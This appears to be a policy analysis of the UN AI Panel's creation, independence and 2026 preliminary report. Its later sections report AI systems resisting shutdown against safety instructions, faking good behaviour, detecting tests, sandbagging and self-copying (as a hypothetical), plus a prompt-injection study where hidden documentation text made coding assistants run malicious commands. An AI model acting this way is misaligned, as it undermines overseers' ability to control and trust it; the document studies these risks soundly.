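The co-facilitators brought early warning back in the elements paper. The Panel would "conduct horizon scanning", a systematic search for early signs of change, and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Nineteen days later, they replaced both tasks in the zero draft of the resolution with "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". This wording would have allowed the Panel to issue warnings without requiring it to. Revision 2 no longer included the word "timely".

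Revision 2 changed the status of extra reports. In the zero draft and revision 1, the Panel's outputs were "including" one annual report, so that report was the minimum. In revision 2, which the UN published as *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the wording for the Panel's assessments became "amounts to" one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". A strict reading makes the briefs part of the annual report, while a looser one lets the Panel publish them whenever it likes. The difference determines whether the Panel could report on an urgent matter in, say, October instead of waiting until July.

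Revision 2 also added that the report must be "non-prescriptive".

By revision 1 the negotiators had removed "capabilities" from the list of things the Panel would assess. The word matters for frontier risk because a laboratory can test an AI system for a capability, such as self-copying, before it harms anyone. The Panel can still discuss such tests under "risks", so the removal changes only the emphasis. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published 13 days before revision 1, had listed capabilities first among the things that countries need to understand together.

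In the same revision, negotiators also removed "model biases" and capacity gaps from the Panel's task, so they did not single out frontier risk. Bias is a central concern of people who want the UN to focus on present harm. ICC had asked what "model biases" meant and had requested a clear statement that the Panel would not do new research. Revision 1 limited the Panel to "synthesising and analysing existing research". Both changes match what ICC wanted, but governments may have wanted them too, so this does not prove that ICC caused them.

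The zero draft's paragraph on the Dialogue left out the Compact's phrase on human oversight. Revision 1 restored it, and the Dialogue was to "promote" robust human oversight of AI. Revision 2 made it one of six subjects for discussion. It remains on that list, beside "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and is the closest the resolution comes to mentioning control.

The exclusion of military AI grew stricter with each revision from June onwards. In revision 2, the preamble only described the Compact as non-military. Revision 3 applied the limit to the resolution itself, and revision 4 applied it to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". Without that last change, the resolution could have been read as covering only civilian AI while still letting the experts write about military uses. Civilian and military AI are hard to separate when models are general-purpose, since a company can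 sell the same model to a bank and a defence ministry.

### The dispute over government guidance

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77, gives the fullest account of the disputes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel guidance on its administration and governance. The richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. Oweke was a party to the dispute, and "tenuous" is his side's description of its request.

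The drafts fit his account. In the zero draft, the Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the five regional groups. Most of the power would have belonged to an Expert Committee of 20, chosen by Guterres, which would have defined the research areas and overseen everything the Panel published. Revision 1 gave governments more control. It proposed a Plenary on AI, a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and "provide input" to it. The Plenary would also have elected half of the 20-member committee that appointed the experts.

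Revision 2, issued twenty days later, removed both the Plenary and the appointment committee. The Panel would instead hear governments' views once a year in the General Assembly. Revision 3 raised this to at most two meetings a year, where it has stayed. The United Nations' *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025), sent with revision 2, described the draft as a mix of member states' edits and "bridging proposals" for the points on which they differed. The sequence of changes suggests that revision 2 was a concession to the countries that feared interference, and that the second yearly meeting was a smaller concession to the others, but this is an inference because the drafts don't show which countries wanted each change.

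### Nominations, employers and UN agencies

Negotiators argued over nominations until the end. In revisions 2 and 3, Guterres was to give "due consideration" to names put forward by member states and by others. Revision 4 dropped the phrase, and the adopted text restored it for member states only. A company or university can still suggest someone, but the resolution doesn't instruct Guterres to consider the suggestion. This is one of the few late changes that match a position on the record, since the Group of 77 had listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities.

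The limit on members from one country was also dropped and then restored. Revision 3 allowed at most two members of the same nationality. Revision 4 replaced that with at most two from the same affiliation, such as a company or university, so ten Americans from ten universities could have served. The adopted text has both limits, which means the 40 members must hold at least 20 nationalities between them. The nationality limit deprives the Panel of some expertise on frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading systems. The loss is smaller than it looks, since many people who work in American laboratories are citizens of other countries.

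Keeping technology companies at a distance was much less contentious, according to Oweke. Even so, the rule on conflicts of interest changed between drafts. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests, revision 2 only encouraged them to, and revision 3 required it again. ICC welcomed disclosure but wanted company scientists on the Panel because so many breakthroughs come from the private sector. The resolution allows at most two from each company.

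Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN's own bodies. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates because donor funding was shrinking, and lobbying governments to negotiate in the agencies' favour. The zero draft named three UN bodies to support the Panel: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Revision 2 named none. From revision 3 on, the text refers to a UN inter-agency working group on AI. According to Oweke, member states did not want to give the digital office the job of supporting the Panel.

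### What the Dialogue should produce

The negotiators changed their minds most often about the result of the Dialogue:

- Zero draft: a summary by the co-chairs.
- Revision 1: a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt, prepared whenever the Dialogue met in New York.
- Revision 2: a "substantive chapter" on AI governance in the 2027–28 review of the Compact.
- Revision 3: a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before the review.
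- Revision 4: a negotiated declaration that companies and civil society groups could also endorse.
- Adopted text: consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings".

All the versions after the zero draft also kept the co-chairs' summary. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that the resolution proposed in revision 3 was contentious, and calls the last change, from a declaration to common understandings, the most significant one after revision 4. That change may also have led a delegation to break the silence in July, although the nominations clause is an equally plausible reason.

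The Group of 77 had asked for "a clear outcome for the dialogue", while ICC supported a non-binding result so that delegates could exchange experience "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Common understandings fall between these positions because governments must try to agree on something, but no one has specified what kind of document it should be or what happens if they fail.

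This dispute mattered for catastrophic risk because a negotiated declaration would be an obvious place for the Assembly to recognise loss of control as a shared concern, if governments ever wanted that. Negotiation could also water the idea down, as the two resolutions of 2024 show. The adopted text gives governments a weaker instrument and less to dispute.

### The positions on record

The UN's summary of the adoption meeting reports only two statements on the AI text. In one, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, and thanked Kenya for representing the group through eight months of talks. He said the group had been flexible, but that this did not mean it was willing to compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost, the need for robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions". He also called for "continuity of the mechanisms under a strong intergovernmental framework".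 The statement does not use the word "risk", and the dangers it mentions are wider technological divides and the exclusion of developing countries from decisions.

Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue. He told the Assembly that the two bodies would build countries' capacity, especially in developing countries, through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences". The Group of 77 understood capacity in more material terms, and could point to a clause in the resolution that mentions high-performance computing.

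The joint statement is the main evidence of China's views in August 2025. Britain, China and the United States each gave their own position in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel. Britain stressed the Panel's independence, China wanted capacity-building treated as a "core issue", and the United States objected to both bodies. The American government had changed on 20 January 2025, three days after the first consultation on the resolution. That change does not by itself explain the removal of early warning in March 2025, because the same provision had been dropped from the Compact in 2024, under the previous administration.

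Small states spoke mostly through the blocs, except for Costa Rica, whose ambassador, Chan Valverde, co-led the talks. Her comments were general. Aletihad, an Emirati newspaper, quoted her as saying that with the resolution the UN "reaffirms its central role in guaranteeing that AI will serve humanity".

Outside organisations focused on rights, transparency and their own access. Groups and individuals who had worked on the Compact sent ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) two days after meeting the co-facilitators in April. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported serious concerns about whether the two bodies would promote a transparent approach based on human rights. People worried about extreme risk seem to have been less active than in early 2024, when the Oxford and New York researchers pressed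 the Advisory Body to give more space to extinction.

ICC, the business lobby, came closest to making a request about frontier AI. It proposed that the Panel gather information from bodies "such as the OECD and AI Safety Institutes" and asked whether the Dialogue would complement or replace the summits that began at Bletchley. The negotiators did not add the institutes, and the resolution does not mention the summits.

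### Did capacity-building push out risk?

The final text may reflect a trade. Revision 2 listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue. Revision 3 expanded this item to 41 words about access to AI applications, computing power and skills in developing countries. A new paragraph tied the work of the Panel and the Dialogue to the UN's capacity-building. The item on safe, secure and trustworthy AI did not change.

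The dates do not support the suspicion. Early warning was gone from the text by 19 March and "capabilities" by 15 May, but the long capacity clause was not added until 24 June. Much of that clause's wording came from the Compact, so developing countries were mostly recovering something that heads of state had already agreed. Delegates might have struck a bargain in private in the spring, but none of the published accounts describes one. Oweke lists quarrels involving governments, companies and UN agencies, but none over catastrophic risk. He could have left one out, since his subject was the Panel's independence.

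It seems more likely that few delegations cared enough about early warning to defend it, and unusual duties tend to be the first dropped when a mandate is vague. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) observed that revision 2 gave fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the Panel and adopted a "vague" resolution "out of political expediency".

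The development agenda touched directly on frontier risk in one place. Revision 3 added "the development of open-source software, open data, and open AI models" to the Dialogue's subjects, and it stayed in the final text. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, and the Advisory Body had raised the question of limits for the most advanced ones. The resolution does not mention limits, although delegates can bring them up.

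### The fate of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation of the 2024 report | Global Digital Compact | Resolution 79/325 | Position in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Commitment to create it | 40 members and one report a year | Survived, without quarterly digests or a specific task of reporting new risks |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Commitment to start it | One meeting a year | Survived, at half the proposed frequency and without incident sharing |
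| 3. Standards exchange | Call for standards bodies to cooperate | Compatible governance approaches as a topic | Dropped as an institution |
| 4. Capacity development network | Promise of partnerships and training | Capacity gaps as a topic; encouragement to UN agencies | Deferred |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Request for financing options | Voluntary donations for the Panel and the Dialogue only | Deferred |
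| 6. Data framework | Request for a UN working group on data governance | Open data as a topic | Passed to another UN process |
| 7. AI office | Request for a proposal for a digital office | Support from existing UN staff | Replaced by an office for all digital technology |

Governments kept the two cheapest proposals but gave neither its own budget. The proposal for a much more expensive fund had become a request for ideas before the Advisory Body's cost estimate could influence anyone.

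The Group of 77 therefore got less than the length of the capacity-building clauses suggests. The resolution gave developing countries stronger language but no new money, and it did not create the network, the fund or the data framework. It also left out particular tasks that supporters of work on frontier risk wanted for the Panel and the Dialogue, but both bodies exist and can take up the subject.

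The missing AI office also affects how the UN handles risk, because the Advisory Body had counted on that office to bring risk thresholds to the dialogue. Under the resolution, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and they choose the main topics.

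## How free is the Panel to report on catastrophic risk?

No government or UN official can edit what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes, so its 40 members can be as blunt about catastrophic risk as they can agree to be. They are constrained more by having to work from existing research, not being allowed to prescribe policy, having no right to see companies' data, and relying partly on donors.

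### Warnings between annual reports

Suppose that in October 2026 a government institute publishes tests in which a widely used AI model copied itself out of a sealed network. The Panel published its first report in July, and its next is due at the second Dialogue, which the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* dates to May 2027. Governments would want an assessment long before then.

The Panel could publish a thematic brief. The UN General Assembly allowed briefs whenever the Panel "deems necessary" but did not make clear whether they could be published separately from the annual report, and the members have decided that they can. In the Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised briefs during the year "addressing developments as they arise". No government could order or block one in October. Tony Oweke, the former Group of 77 negotiator,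 warned in his Council on Foreign Relations article that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so a hurried one would be easier to attack.

The co-chairs can also address the General Assembly up to twice a year, and did so for the first time on 19 June 2026. The resolution has no procedure for calling such a meeting at short notice.

The Panel doesn't have to use either route. Negotiators removed early warning from its tasks, but the UN describes it as "an early-warning system and evidence engine" in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. If the members said nothing in October, they would fall short of the description on their own website but would not breach their mandate.

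### What the members may write

The Panel's subject is the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The resolution does not rank these or exclude any civilian risk for being too extreme or speculative, so catastrophic risk is within the mandate. An annual report has to cover opportunities too, but a brief could address a single risk.

The Panel works by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". In the October case, its members could compare the institute's tests with others, point out weaknesses and explain how far the results agree, but repeating the tests would go beyond their task. The members would not have to wait for a journal to review the results, since the Preliminary Report cites preprints and company publications, including Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI.

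The rule against new research is easy to get around because the members also do research outside the Panel. The Preliminary Report cites papers that Bengio, Tuka Alhanai of New York University Abu Dhabi and Anna Korhonen of Cambridge wrote with colleagues. A member could test the escaping model in her own laboratory and publish the result for the Panel to cite. This would take weeks at best, and critics could fairly ask who had checked the work.

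The report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The members could write that the model escaped in a certain share of tests, that one safeguard stopped it, and that copies become harder to delete with each day of delay, but they could not tell governments to suspend the model. A conditional statement is probably allowed, for example that a government would have to act within a week to delete every copy. The resolution doesn't assign anyone to judge such cases.

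In person, the co-chairs have been less restrained. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record, Ressa told the General Assembly in June that "the window to act is open" and that the Panel was asking governments to act. Bengio spoke of "the urgency to act now". Neither named a policy, so they stayed narrowly within the rule.

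### Evidence the members cannot demand

The October case is fairly easy because a public institute ran the tests and published them. If the developer had found the problem and kept quiet, the Panel might never hear of it. The resolution gives the members no right to a company's test results, its incident records or the model itself. They may "consult informally with external experts", so they can talk to a company engineer, but an engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot tell them much.

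The Panel therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the members for relying on developers' evidence about what AI can do while warning that developers often assess the safety of their own systems. The five critics are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body. Their complaint is fair. The resolution leaves the members few alternatives, but they could at least state whether anyone independent of the developer has checked each important claim.

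The exclusion of military AI creates another gap. The Panel can write about a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, but probably not about a state weapons laboratory that does the same. If an army lost control of an AI agent that then spread through civilian networks, the Panel could presumably describe the damage to hospitals and banks. It would have a weaker mandate to explain how the agent escaped, which is what other governments would most need to know.

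### The Dialogue's seven themes

The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use AI;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the compatibility of different approaches to governing it;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and robust human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

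A delegate could raise the escaped model under safe systems or human oversight, though neither phrase mentions catastrophe. Member states grouped oversight with transparency and accountability, so many delegates would probably think first of people who review automated decisions. But oversight also covers loss of control, because a person who cannot switch a system off is not overseeing it robustly. Less obviously, delegates could discuss shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities under compatibility, the training of safety testers under capacity, and the release of powerful models under openness.

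Above the list, the Assembly gave the discussions a common aim of helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. This aim doesn't exclude catastrophic risk, since an AI system that shut down power grids would set back all of the goals. But unlike a delegate who asks for computing power, a delegate who raises loss of control has to explain its relevance.

That aim applies only to the Dialogue. The paragraph that sets the Panel's task does not mention development, although a later paragraph stresses that the work of both bodies will help improve capacity-building. Panel members can therefore treat a danger as important in itself, without first showing how it would affect poorer countries.

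The Panel's freedom also lets it bring catastrophic risk to the Dialogue. Each meeting must include a presentation of the Panel's annual report, whatever main topics the Dialogue's co-chairs choose, so ministers will hear about loss of control if the Panel's members include it in the report.

### Comparison with the climate and biodiversity panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, give governments a much larger role than the Panel does. The table relies mainly on Oweke's comparison.

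| | Climate panel | Biodiversity panel | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments help to define them | Governments help to define them | The 40 members |
| Who reviews drafts | Governments and experts | Governments and experts | The members, who may consult outsiders informally |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments | The members |
| Who writes the rules of procedure | A plenary of member states | A plenary of member states | The members |
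| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year, with briefs in between |

Speed is the clearest advantage of the AI Panel's design. If scientists had begun a six-year assessment when the Advisory Body first met in October 2023, they would finish in late 2029, and their report would cover several generations of AI that nobody used any more. But working faster leaves less time for checking. Slower panels give outside reviewers time to find errors, while the AI Panel wrote its first report in about three months.

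Once a government has approved a sentence in a climate summary, it can hardly call it false in the next round of negotiations. The AI Panel's sentences lack that approval and have only the authority of the people who wrote them, so a government that dislikes one can ignore it. Oweke thinks a panel completely cut off from governments risks becoming irrelevant to them, but he also reports that the approval of climate reports has become more difficult as the subject has become more political.

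If governments had to approve the Panel's reports line by line, the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, could have demanded softer wording on frontier AI. The American government opposed having a panel, so it might have blocked the text. The Panel's independence is probably worth more than government approval when it warns of a danger that governments have not yet accepted. Approval would matter more later, if states had to agree on burdensome limits and needed a common set of facts that none of them could reject.

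*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a paper by AI governance researchers at the University of Oxford, recommended an intermediate design, with an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups. This would have given some governments a formal role without requiring all of them to agree.

Under the adopted text, governments can comment but cannot give the Panel instructions. The Assembly meets with the co-chairs "to hear views". The members are also UN experts on mission, and as such have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This legal status gives them immunity from lawsuits over what they write in that role, though an unhappy employer could still cause them problems.

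### How the 40 members were chosen

The UN ran an open call for Panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received applications from over 140 countries. The resolution required expertise in AI or a related field, a balance of regions and sexes, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Guterres had to consider member states' nominees and could not pick UN employees. He published his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, and the Assembly voted eight days later.

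The United States requested a recorded vote, and the list passed 117 to 2, according to the UN summary of the meeting. The American delegate objected that the UN had exceeded its mandate and urged it not "to regulate or stifle" a technology that she said would decide economic and strategic competition. According to AP (2026), she also refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and called the selection "non-transparent."

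The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection to regulation doesn't apply to it. The complaint about transparency has more substance. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. Ukraine abstained, and its delegate objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over his links to a state-owned bank. The UN lists him as a managing director at Sberbank. Without seeing his declaration, other governments cannot tell what he disclosed or how the UN judged it.

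Paraguay also voted against the list and Tunisia abstained, but the UN summary does not record their reasons. Mexico's delegate regretted that one country had forced a vote on the whole list.

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is from Canada and Ressa is from the Philippines. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the methods behind current AI. Ressa is a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. Her main subject is the integrity of information, which was the top concern in the Advisory Body's 2024 poll.

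### Company scientists and safety specialists

Oweke counts four members who work for large American technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* identifies them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Each has a different employer, so the limit of two members per company did not affect them. Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry, and notes that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

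Company scientists could help the Panel report on catastrophic risk because they know how frontier developers test their models, which outsiders mostly have to guess. But they may hesitate to support a sentence that would embarrass their employer, and confidentiality may keep them from sharing the most useful information. None of the Panel's 40 members lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, so the Panel has no current insider at two of the leading developers.

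Few members specialise in frontier safety. Only two of the biographies mention AI safety or alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They belong to Nickel and to Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is a third specialist. The biographies are only a few sentences long and probably leave out some relevant work. Other members specialise in children's rights, linguistics, health, quantum computing and the radiation environment in space. Lior Rokach, of Israel, applies machine learning to cybersecurity. No biography mentions biological weapons, although an engineered epidemic is a standard example of catastrophic misuse.

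If a sociologist of childhood and a physicist both accept a warning about uncontrollable AI, readers have less reason to dismiss it as the preoccupation of a small research community. But with such a broad mix of members, most must rely on a few colleagues to judge the technical evidence.

The limit of two members per nationality spread the seats across 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. But the limit doesn't restrict where members work, and at least six members of other nationalities work at American universities. They include Hoda Heidari of Iran, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, who teaches at Princeton.

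Tucker and colleagues suspect that the Panel's membership shaped its priorities. They found it unclear why the Preliminary Report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk so heavily, and observed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the most prominent members. They wanted to know how the Panel had chosen and ranked its topics, but did not question those members' integrity.

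Bengio had given a partial answer in June. According to UN Transcripts, he told the Assembly that the whole Panel chose seven working groups to cover the most pressing themes for policy. Members then ranked the groups they wanted to join, and everyone could read every group's drafts. None of the seven groups is specifically about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The closest, on security, also covers environmental effects. The Panel's structure therefore gave frontier risk no advantage, and the few specialists in it needed many colleagues to agree with them. But Bengio did not explain how the members decided what to put first in the final text, so the critics' question has not been fully answered.

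### Agreement among 40 people

The resolution does not specify how the members should reach conclusions. In February, Britain's delegate asked them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the rules. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method, including the threshold for consensus.

The Preliminary Report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The note repeats the Advisory Body's odd phrase about "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". Ressa told the Assembly that scientists from different countries had agreed easily on most issues, but that consensus has a drawback. "You build toward the center," she said, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

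This affects catastrophic risk more than most subjects, because experts differ widely about how likely it is. If one member puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 5, both can sign a sentence saying that a disaster "may" happen. The Preliminary Report uses "may" this way for catastrophic outcomes. The word is accurate, but a finance minister can't tell from it how much to spend on prevention.

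Climate scientists reduce this problem in their reports by using terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. Tucker and colleagues want the AI Panel to adopt similar language and to set out competing views where its members disagree. The Panel has described its mandate as documenting "consensus and disagreements", though the resolution does not use those words. Estimates of AI catastrophe are far less reliable than climate projections, so a single agreed figure could mislead. A range, with the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates, would give governments more information than the word "may", and the members could publish one without a new mandate.

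### Money, staff and renewal

The Panel received no new money from the UN's regular budget and relies on donors for what existing UN staff and resources do not cover. The Preliminary Report acknowledges the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation created with wealth from the technology industry. The list includes no AI companies or developing countries.

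The resolution encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public", and naming the donors arguably satisfies this. Tucker and colleagues wanted more disclosure, because the Panel has not said how much each donor gave, what was in kind, or whether any conditions applied. They stressed that the missing information is not evidence that donors influenced the report. They proposed pooling the money so that nobody could link one government's contribution to a particular piece of work.

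The Panel also needs money to meet in person. Its members held over 60 virtual meetings in about three months but met only once for several days in person, in Madrid in April. Bengio told the Assembly that more such meetings would be vital and asked for contributions. Experts who have other jobs and mostly meet by video will find it hard to assess an emergency quickly.

The staff are another possible source of influence. Despite member states' reluctance, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, headed by Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and two of the office's employees handle fundraising and logistics. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. The Panel took some precautions. Its three editors came from the United Nations University and answered to the members on content,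 and according to the Panel's FAQ, the UN does not review or approve its findings. Tucker and colleagues still want a clearer separation from the digital office, because it has its own policies to promote.

The strongest pressure on the Panel may come from the coming review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues under its present terms. The Group of 77 has enough votes to decide this, and its statements on the Panel have mainly concerned development and the inclusion of poorer countries. If the Panel wrote mostly about uncontrollable AI, it could disappoint the governments whose support it needs most, but if it toned down its warnings to keep their votes, it would lose the independence that makes those warnings worth reading. The resolution has no procedure for removing members over what they write, and their terms last until February 2029,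 so the current 40 members have little to lose personally by being frank.

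## What did the Panel's first report say about catastrophic harm and loss of control?

The July 2026 Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. The report does not define loss of control or estimate its likelihood, and much of the evidence it cites for this risk is old or thin. About four times as much of the text concerns unequal access to AI and its uses in development.

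### Six weeks of writing

Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half". She added that its figures ran only to May, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The 58-page report, which includes nine pages of references, covers seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, wellbeing and child safety; and governance.

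Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the Panel's members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. This requirement makes the warnings about loss of control harder to dismiss, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence behind them.

Small errors in the report show how fast the members worked. The reference list includes the same report twice. The executive summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, while the main text gives the year as 1940 and specifies that the figure covers only the United States. These errors do not affect the findings on risk, but they suggest that the citations are worth checking. The members expect to publish a more comprehensive report in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

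### Loss of control

The word "catastrophic" appears twice in the report, "loss of control" five times and "extinction" not at all. The main statement on control is an entry of about 85 words in a chapter on AI agents. The members wrote there that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. They thought current oversight could not manage this risk because it does not reliably catch a model that fakes good behaviour, pursues hidden goals or recognises when it is being tested. They cited no source in this entry.

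In the governance chapter, the members repeated that methods for retaining control were underdeveloped. They cited a 2015 paper on "corrigibility" by Nate Soares and three colleagues, a theoretical study of how to design an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper states the problem well, but it is not evidence of which methods engineers had in 2026.

The members also wrote that progress may speed up if AI does more of the work of building AI, making it harder for people to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. They wrote that AI developers "reportedly" generate 75 per cent of their new code with AI. Their source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, so the figure probably describes only Google. They had better evidence from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Agents beat human researchers on tasks that took up to two hours,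 but the agents' success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The members added that AI systems had improved since that study, so its results were a minimum.

The Panel's members did not use a graded scale of confidence for these claims, so a reader has to judge their certainty from the verbs. They stated as fact that the risk grows and that reliable methods are lacking, but wrote "may" about catastrophe. They also listed seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and biological misuse. Loss of control is not on the list, although experts disagree about it at least as much as about jobs. The list gives only examples, so the omission may mean little.

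### Deception and broken instructions

According to the executive summary, AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and evidence of agents violating instructions "is accumulating". The main text cites only one source for the shutdown behaviour, a May 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues. The survey was more than two years old when the Panel reported, so it cannot cover agents released since. The Panel's members may well be right, but they did not explain how often current agents resist shutdown, or what the experimenters had asked them to do.

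This omission matters because the meaning of a result depends on the test conditions. If researchers tell an agent to finish a task no matter what and it disables an off-switch, the result shows that the agent can do this and that it puts the task above the switch. It would be much more worrying if the agent disabled the switch after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown, because it would have disobeyed a plain instruction.

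The Panel's members cited a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, which found that large language models often detect when someone is evaluating them. They also cited work by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly in a test. From these papers they concluded that a model "could be instructed by humans or autonomously choose" to hide a dangerous ability. But van der Weij's team had prompted or trained its models to underperform, so its work supports only the claim about human instruction.

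The members' practical point holds even if no model has yet deliberately underperformed on a test. Companies decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing it. If the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

### Attacks on computer systems

The evidence on hacking is the most detailed and the newest in the report. The members described software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found in the spring of 2026. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Another, in the video-processing program FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years even though automated tools had run the faulty code five million times.

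Most of these claims come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in its model's reputation, and some come from its customers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The members called this a 1,000 per cent surge, but by their own figures it was at least 1,300 per cent. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in a year.

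This evidence shows that a model can find security holes, mostly when defenders ask it to, but not how much damage criminals have done with AI. The executive summary mentions documented cases of criminals using AI in cyberattacks, without a source. The only such case in the references is Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign. The members cited it in a box about open-source models, although the attackers used Anthropic's own Claude, which is not open.

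Attackers can also target AI agents. Yue Liu and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in material that coding assistants would read, such as documentation, and got them to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. This matters for control too, because an outsider may be able to direct an agent that an operator has given access to a company's network.

### Biological weapons

The members were most cautious about biological misuse. They wrote that studies, which they did not name, show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using engineered biological agents. But they called the extent of the danger and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "poorly understood". Elsewhere they mentioned that AI might help private actors spread biological threats, citing an October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua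 Bengio chairs for another group of governments.

The subject takes up less than 1 per cent of the main text. The report reasonably lists it among the evidence gaps, since a model can answer exam questions about viruses without helping anyone to grow one. But a finance minister deciding whether to pay for pandemic defences would learn nothing from the report about the size of the threat. The members also excluded state weapons programmes, which they considered outside their civilian mandate.

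### What the co-chairs added at the launch

The most widely quoted warning about catastrophe, Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, comes from the press release, not the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the release at length. In the report, the members wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That claim is narrower, because an agent can violate an instruction without harming anyone, for example by changing a file it was told to leave alone. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, attributed the broader claim to the whole Panel.

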